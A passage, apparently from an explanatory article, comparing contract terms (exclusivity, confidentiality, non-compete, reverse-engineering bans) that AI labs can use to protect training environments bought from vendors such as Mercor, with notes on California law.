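|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | Stops the vendor from reselling the files, whether or not they are secret | The vendor can build a similar environment |
| Confidentiality | Can cover information that might not qualify as a trade secret | Does not bind a thief who never agreed to it |
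| Bar on serving rivals | Keeps the vendor from using its general skill for a competitor | Costs the vendor other customers, so it will want a higher price |
| Ban on reverse engineering | Forbids study of a purchased environment that trade secret law would allow | Binds only the customer |

Contract terms that bar a vendor from serving a lab's rivals give the broadest protection, because they cover the experience that the vendor's staff gain on a project. California voids terms that bar employees from working for rivals. Since 2024, it has also let employees sue over these terms and applied the ban to agreements signed in other states. It is more lenient with restrictions between businesses, which it judges by their effect on competition. A lab could probably pay Mercor not to work on similar projects for a competitor, but it could not stop Mercor's project manager from joining that competitor.

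Contracts also make some claims easier to prove. If a vendor promised exclusivity, the lab only has to show that the vendor sold the files to someone else, not that the buyer trained a model on them. But if an individual contractor leaks the files, the lab might recover very little, since one person could rarely cover the loss of a suite worth millions.
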